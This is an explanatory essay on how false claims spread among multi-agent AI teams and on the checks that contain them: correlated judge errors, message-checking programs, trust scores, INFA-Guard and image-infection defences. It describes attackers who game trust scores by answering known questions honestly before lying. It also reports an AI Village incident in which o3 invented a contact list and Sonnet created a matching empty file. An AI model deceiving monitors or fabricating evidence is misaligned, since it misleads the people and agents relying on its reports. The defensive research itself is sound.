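On the first of Kohli's three datasets, a panel of nine judges voted correctly 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8 percent of the time. If the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94 percent of the time. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

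Voting still helped. A team rarely knows in advance which model will do best, so the panel should also be compared with the average judge. On the first dataset, it beat the nine judges' average of 67.5 percent by more than four points. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed all of its members.

Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, often on sentences the annotators disagreed about. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from the models reading the labels the same way. All nine models, for instance, tended to see contradictions where people did not. But this can't be the main explanation, because the correlation was at least as high on the task of choosing the better response, which had definite right answers.

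The forecasting figure probably overstates the problem. Two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 70 percent chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens, because nobody could have known the outcome. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work and may reflect different kinds of questions.

Choosing models from different companies helped only a little in Kohli's tests, where the average correlation was 0.44 within a company's family of models and 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In *SynthAVE* the gap was wider, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Even at 0.34, a panel of any size is worth no more than three independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation in Kohli's main test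 from 0.39 to 0.46.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people too. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder to catch by asking another model.

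A wrong answer can win a vote among agents if enough of them make the same mistake, whereas a few right votes will beat wrong ones that are scattered. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4 percent, although with so many models some of those answers would have been lucky guesses.

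More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The best stable method Kohli tried recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. By the formula, lowering the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2. Ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. The human figure is probably somewhat generous because it treats annotators as independent once the difficulty of each item is taken into account. Still, adding one human check to a panel of models may help more than adding several more models.

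These studies gave all the models the same question and the same material. In a working team, agents may read different sources, which should lower the correlation further. This could matter a great deal, because an error in shared input did much more damage in Yu and colleagues' experiments. If a team runs six different models on the same outdated document, the variety of models protects it against misreading the document but not against errors in the document itself.

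### Counting one report twice

Reports can also look more independent than they are when agents pass them on. Suppose agent A tells B and C that the program needs version 2 of pandas, and both tell D. D may take the claim as confirmed because it came from two agents, although only A read a source.

If A is right with probability 0.65 and D had no view before, D should believe the claim with probability 0.65. If D treats the two reports as independent, it squares the odds of 0.65 to 0.35 and arrives at 0.78. If B, C and D keep exchanging views, the same report can return to D many times. Counting it four times raises D's probability to 0.92, and counting it eight times raises it to 0.99.

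Engineers who combine readings from several robots or sensors have long had this problem. *State Estimation* (2026) describes it as circular reasoning, in which two connected robots take turns sending each other their estimates and each treats what it receives as new information. Their calculated uncertainty shrinks with every exchange, even if neither robot has measured anything new.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots, where possible, send only what is new since the last exchange instead of their whole current estimate. For AI agents, this would mean passing on evidence rather than conclusions. B could tell D that it has read A's note and has nothing to add, which would give D no reason to become more confident.

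### Combining reports of unknown origin

When a robot can't tell how far two estimates overlap, it can use a cautious method called covariance intersection. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P and estimate x are

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × (ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂)

Here ω is a weight between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make the result as precise as possible. The standard formula for independent estimates gives both terms full weight, so 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂. In covariance intersection, the weights add up to one, so the method never counts more than one report's worth of information.

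*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates this with two estimates, each with variance 1. Combining them as independent estimates gives a variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. If the estimates are 10 and 12, both methods could give 11, but only the first would assign it a lower variance than either original estimate.

Covariance intersection can still reduce uncertainty when the two estimates have different strengths. Suppose one robot knows an object's east–west position with variance 1 and its north–south position with variance 4, and a second robot's variances are reversed. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6 in each direction. The total is 3.2, compared with 5 for either robot alone and 1.6 if the estimates were independent.

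Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method does better than covariance intersection at combining two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. Covariance intersection is not always the best method for combining three or more.

The formula needs numbers with known variances, which AI agents' claims rarely have, but the same principle applies. If D doesn't know where two matching claims came from, it should count them as one. If two claims cover different things, such as which version the program needs and which version the customer has, D can use both.

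This caution also makes D ignore real confirmation. The average of two estimates with variance 1 and a known correlation c has variance (1 + c) / 2. If D knew that c was 0.2, it could claim a variance of 0.6 instead of 1. A record of where each claim came from would let D use some of this confirmation.

Such a record is useful only if it names both the source and the agent that read it. If B and C just repeat A's note, D has one reading of one document. If all three read the old document themselves, D has some protection against misreading but none against the document being outdated. If C read the customer's requirements instead, D has a second source, and a disagreement between C and A would be worth investigating.

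Even a complete record can show only which documents two agents read, not whether their models tend to misread documents in the same way, so agents that read different documents may still make correlated errors. A team can estimate that correlation only by testing its models on questions with known answers, as Kohli did. A compromised agent may also invent a source, so records help against deception only if someone can open the source and check it.

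## Which checks and barriers limit the spread, and at what cost?

A safeguard can make agents less likely to adopt a false claim, reduce the number of agents that receive it, or shorten the time until someone corrects it. Each of these lowers the reproduction number, R, in the same proportion. Suppose an affected agent exposes three others on average and half of them adopt the claim:

R = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

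If a limit on messages halves the number of agents exposed from 3 to 1.5, R falls to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A check that halves adoption from 0.5 to 0.25 gives the same result, 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, as does correcting agents in half the time. In a large network, one mistake would then affect an average of 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents, including the first, instead of spreading further with each generation. Halving both exposure and adoption would lower R to 0.375 and the average to 1.6 agents.

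These measures differ more in their drawbacks than in their effects on R. Limiting messages also blocks true reports. A good check blocks mostly false reports, but it takes time and computation. Faster repair doesn't block any messages, but someone still has to redo the work that agents based on the false claim before the repair.

### Checking each message

Xie and colleagues built a program that intercepts and checks the messages agents in a team send each other. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the record passes. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it drops the claim and sends the rest of the message so that the team doesn't stall.

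Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it, and the program has three modes for handling them. In Speed mode, it passes them on labeled as unverified. In Balanced mode, it looks up evidence for those that come from agents in central roles, such as coordinators, and in Strict mode, it looks up evidence for all of them.

The researchers tested the program on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and compared it with three other methods. In the first, agents review their own messages before sending them. The second, AGrail, accepts or rejects whole messages. The third, a control-flow guard, checks only whether work passes between agents along permitted routes.

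| Method | Runs with no falsehood in the final result | Runs with a usable result and no falsehood | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
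| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the falsehood out of most results mainly by stopping the team from finishing, so the share of usable results is the better measure. Unprotected teams in a related test used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds per run. Compared roughly with those teams, Speed used about three times as many tokens and Strict about eight times as many.

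The 89 percent is an average that includes plain false claims, which seldom reached the final result even without protection. For claims disguised as company policy or as an urgent security fix, the averages are 86 percent for Speed, 90 for Balanced and 93 for Strict. The lowest figure was 58 percent, for Speed in LangGraph against the policy claims. Balanced raised that to 86 percent but used nearly three times as many tokens. Against the security claims in LangGraph, all three modes reached 77 percent, so looking up evidence did not improve the figure.

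Detecting a false claim did little good unless the program also blocked or rewrote it. When the researchers turned off those steps, only 3 percent of runs ended without the falsehood, although the program still used about 35,000 tokens. When they turned off the splitting of messages into claims, 40 percent of runs ended without it.

The researchers also compiled the evidence the program consulted, and their attacker did not adapt to the program. A company whose own documents are out of date should expect worse results.

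Huang and colleagues tried two simpler checks. The Challenger is a passage added to every agent's instructions that allows it to question the results it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects it. The researchers tested them on programming tasks in the two more vulnerable systems, Self-collaboration, which is a chain, and Camel, which is flat. These are the percentages of tasks that Self-collaboration solved:

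| Check | No faulty agent | One agent told to make subtle errors | Errors inserted into one agent's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

When an agent was told to make errors, the two checks together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4 percent. This was the best result, from one of the two systems. In Self-collaboration, the Challenger alone recovered 83 to 88 percent of the loss, and it doesn't require an agent that sees every message. Neither check noticeably reduced accuracy when no agent was faulty. The paper doesn't report token use or delay, but an Inspector needs at least one extra model call per message.

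These checks suit programming, because another agent can often see that a program is wrong. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two checks against attackers who argued for wrong answers to commonsense questions. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, 59 percent of agents were wrong after three rounds of discussion. The Challenger lowered this to 46 percent and the Inspector to 27 percent. With Qwen3-235B, a larger model, 79 percent were wrong without a defence, 73 percent with the Challenger and 76 percent with the Inspector. A check that relies on a model's own judgement may therefore achieve very little when the claim is hard to test and the model is easily persuaded.

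### Trust based on an agent's record

Agents could also resist false claims by being more sceptical of everyone. According to Banerjee and Moghaddas, adding a simple prior belief to an agent's instructions can shift it anywhere from readily accepting its peers' claims to never accepting them. But an agent that never accepts its peers' claims will also ignore their corrections. Adaptive trust is meant to avoid this by making agents sceptical only of peers with a poor record.

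Abedini and colleagues tested this with an owner who gives the team some questions whose answers the owner already knows. Each agent's trust score is the square of its accuracy, so an agent that answers 80 percent correctly scores 0.64. The owner attaches the sender's score to each message and tells the receivers to rely on that score. In the simplest version, the owner sets the scores after ten questions and never changes them. An attacker who knows which questions these are can answer them correctly and then start lying.

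The table shows how often honest agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one.

| Model | No trust scores | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, attacker prepares | Updated scores, attacker prepares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
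| Average | 22% | 7% | 73% | 22% |

Fixed scores are far worse than no scores against an attacker that prepares. The attacker scores 1 and four honest neighbours score 0.64 each, so the neighbours would outweigh it by 2.56 to 1 if the receiver added up the scores as instructed. The agents probably deferred to the highest-scoring speaker instead.

In the last column, the owner also updates the scores on a random fifth of the later questions. This undoes most of the damage, but on average the team does only as well as it would have without trust scores. The owner must also know the answers to that fifth of the questions, which is rare in ordinary work. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who wants to change only one decision could answer everything else honestly and keep a high score until then.

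*DynaTrust* (2026) continually revises its trust in each agent based on that agent's whole history, to counter attackers that behave well at first. It reports a higher success rate and fewer false alarms than earlier defences.

### Limiting how many agents a message reaches

A company can keep a false claim away from most of its agents by dividing them into separate groups. If 30 agents work in five groups of six with no links between groups, a false claim can affect at most six agents, however readily they believe it. It may still spread easily within a group, since claims spread faster when the agents linked to any one agent are also linked to each other.

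Separation also blocks corrections. If only one of the 30 agents has read the customer's requirements, the 24 agents outside its group can't learn from it. The company would then need five agents to read the requirements, one in each group.

If the groups exchange reports, the formula for R applies to groups instead of agents. Suppose an affected group sends a report to four others, and each adopts its false claim with probability 0.2. R between groups is then 0.8, so the spread eventually stops. Reports between groups are also a good place for a resource-intensive check, because there are far fewer of them than messages within groups.

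A read-only channel lets one group read another's work without writing anything back. In the earlier example of research and coding agents, this lowered R from 1.12 to 0.8. However, the coding agents could no longer report that something from the research agents had failed in testing, so a person would have to pass on such reports. Similarly, a read-only file of customer requirements prevents agents from replacing the customer's version of pandas with their own guesses, but also from correcting the file if it is out of date.

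Rationing gives each sender a fixed budget of exposures, which limits reach without fixing who may talk to whom. Halving the budget halves the reproduction number R in any network. How much rationing hurts performance depends on what agents leave out, which is why Chu and Shen's team did much better when the receiver first said which table entry it needed.

Agents can also work alone before they talk. If each one reads the sources and records an answer before seeing any other, nothing can spread between them at that stage, and the team can compare the answers later. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, along with varying the order in which agents then speak. In one test by Lee and colleagues, a vote on the first answers would have beaten a long discussion while using far fewer resources. The drawback is that every agent has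 to read the sources itself.

The case for separate groups and read-only channels rests on models of spread, not trials with working teams. The models show the direction of the effect and perhaps its rough size, but not how much useful work a real team would lose.

### Finding and repairing affected agents

Removing the source of a claim is not enough once other agents have adopted it. Zhou and colleagues compared a defence that dealt only with the original attackers with one that also treated the agents they had converted. The attack's success rate was 11 percent higher under the narrower defence when attackers had poisoned agents' memories, and 30 percent higher when they had used hostile tools.

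INFA-Guard, built by Zhou and colleagues, therefore looks for both attackers and converted agents. A small neural network follows each agent's messages from round to round and estimates how likely the agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to have been converted. An attacker's messages are hostile from the start, while a converted agent's messages change over the rounds. A claim can reach a converted agent only through a neighbour, so if the neural network flags an agent whose neighbours all look sound, INFA-Guard either clears that agent or checks the neighbours again. It replaces suspected attackers with copies of an agent classified as sound and uses a language model to correct the replies of converted agents, so every position in the team stays filled.

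In tests of three kinds of attack, using five datasets and two models, 43 percent of agents on average gave wrong or harmful outputs after three rounds without a defence. G-Safeguard, an earlier system that looks only for attackers, lowered this to 16 percent. INFA-Guard, which also looks for agents that attackers have converted, lowered it to 10 percent. The systems also differ in how they repair the team, so finding converted agents may not explain the whole difference. Without retraining, INFA-Guard roughly halved the share of affected agents in teams of 20 and 50.

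INFA-Guard used only 7 to 9 percent more tokens than an unprotected team, far less than the claim-tracking program, because a small network handles most of the processing. However, it must be trained on labelled examples of attacks, so it is unclear how well it would detect honest mistakes. It also can't act until the agents have exchanged at least one round of messages.

Agents can also examine themselves. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) developed a "foresight" defence against hostile images like the one in the Agent Smith experiment. Each agent keeps a small album of images and passes some on in conversation. The attacker designs an image that agents will pick repeatedly.

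Before talking to anyone, an agent holds practice conversations with itself in several roles. An infected agent keeps picking the same image and giving the same kind of answer, while a healthy one varies both. If both vary too little, the agent removes images from its album. If its behaviour has just changed abruptly, it deletes the newest image. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting any half that looks infected until only a few images are left to delete.

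In the paper's model of spread, agents meet in random pairs, and only one agent in each pair passes an image to the other. An infected agent therefore passes on the hostile image at most once every two rounds on average, so the outbreak dies out if this repair clears more than half of infected agents per round. In separate tests, the defence identified at least 88 percent of infected agents and removed 97.7 percent of hostile images. Together these rates would clear about 86 percent of infected agents per round, giving an R of at most 0.5 / 0.86 = 0.58.

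The main results agree with this estimate. Without a defence, the hostile image eventually spread from four infected agents to all 128. With the foresight defence, it never reached more than 5.5 percent of agents, and in most tests the agents deleted it before their first conversation. Another method, Cowpox, spreads a "cure" image the same way the hostile one spreads. It later reduced the number of infected agents, but by then nearly every agent had been infected at some point.

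The practice conversations doubled the running time. Cleaning also removed about a fifth of the harmless images, and the defence wrongly flagged 6 to 7 percent of healthy agents. If that happened in every round, a healthy agent would be wrongly flagged about four times in the 64 rounds of the main experiment. This may be why agents running InternVL2, one of the four models tested, picked images with only 54 percent of the variety seen in an unattacked system.

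The researchers tested the defence only on hostile images and only with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It would probably miss the false note about pandas, because an agent misled by the note can still respond normally on every other topic, and an agent with the correct information will repeat it just as consistently.

### When the checker fails

A central checker sees every message and can stop an error before it spreads, but when it accepts a false claim, the whole team may rely on it. Suppose the agents in a team of 20 make 100 mistakes, and each mistake would affect four agents if nobody checked, for 400 cases in all. A checker stops 94 of the mistakes, misses five and confirms one as true. The five it misses still affect four agents each, and the one it confirms affects all 20, for a total of 40 cases. Even if the checker confirmed all six mistakes it failed to stop, the total would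 be 120, still well below 400.

A reasonably accurate checker is worth having for ordinary mistakes, although half of the remaining harm in this example comes from a single failure that affects every agent at once. The trade-off is different when an attacker targets the checker. In experiments by Abedini and colleagues, attacks from the hub of a star network succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent from the edge, and a checker that handles every message is in a similar position to the hub.

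A checker that remembers confirmed claims can also block corrections to its own mistakes. The program Xie and colleagues built blocks claims that contradict its record. If it wrongly confirms that the customer uses version 2 of pandas, it will return a correct message about version 1 to its sender for rewriting. The researchers did not report a test in which the record was wrong. A designer could limit this danger by having the program reopen a confirmed claim when a message contradicts it, though the program would then have to check some claims twice.

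Adding another checker helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose each of two checkers misses 6 percent of false claims. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same claim 0.06² = 0.36 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the average in Kohli's main test of nine language models, the figure is

0.06² + 0.39 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 2.6 percent

That is less than half of what one checker misses, but seven times what two independent checkers would miss. Requiring both checkers to approve every message also blocks more true claims. If each blocks 5 percent of true claims, together they could block up to 10 percent.

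A checker with its own evidence can do better because it doesn't have to judge a claim from the message alone. For the policy claims in LangGraph, looking up evidence raised the claim-tracking program's success from 58 to about 85 percent. But the evidence has to come from a different source from the agent's, because a checker that consults the same outdated document will confirm the agent's mistake. The checker also has to use the evidence it has, which the air-defence adviser on USS Vincennes failed to do.

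The most promising arrangement is probably two checkers that use different sources and can't see each other's verdicts, though no experiment described here has tested it. It would reduce the risk that every agent accepts the same false claim, but if all messages must pass through both checkers, the failure of either could stop the team. Checks that each agent runs itself, such as the Challenger, avoid this bottleneck, but agents running the same model may all accept the same falsehood.

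### Agents from several organisations

Most of these safeguards assume that one owner controls the whole team. Reid and colleagues, in a framework written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, distinguish three situations by who is able to act. In the simplest, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and none can control the whole system. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The failures that can occur within one organisation can also occur in the other two situations.

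For a single organisation, the framework recommends that agents:

- hand over work in a fixed format with required fields instead of free text;
- use a mix of models;
- label shared files with their origin;
- check the final result against the user's original request;
- save earlier states, so that the team can return to one from before an error.

A case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files, illustrates why it matters to label where shared information came from. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. A label saying who had created the file, and from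 what, would have given them a reason to doubt it. The group already used a mix of models, but this did not stop the error.

The framework contains no new experiments, and the evidence for its recommendations is uneven. Kohli's results suggest that mixing models helps only a little. Xie and colleagues tested automatic checks on messages between agents, and Ma and colleagues tested a limited form of returning to an earlier state, in which an agent deletes its newest image. Reid and colleagues rank fixed formats among the most effective measures, but the support they describe is mainly developers' experience and studies of how teams fail, one of which attributed about a third of failures to poor coordination between agents. A fixed format makes a missing field obvious but won't reveal an incorrect entry, such as the wrong version of pandas.

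Few of the tested safeguards would work unchanged across organisational boundaries. The claim-tracking program, the trust scores and INFA-Guard all need someone who can see every agent's messages, and INFA-Guard must also be able to replace agents. An organisation can still check what its own agents receive, tell them to challenge it, and clean up their memories. It can't make a partner do the same, so a claim it has removed may come back in the partner's next message.

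A company may also be in this position without knowing it. Reid and colleagues warn that a customer who uses an AI browser or a personal agent adds an outside agent to a system the company thought it controlled alone. They call for standards that would give agents lasting identities. Without these, a company can't build a reliable record of how far to trust an outside agent, because one that has lost its trust could return under a new name.
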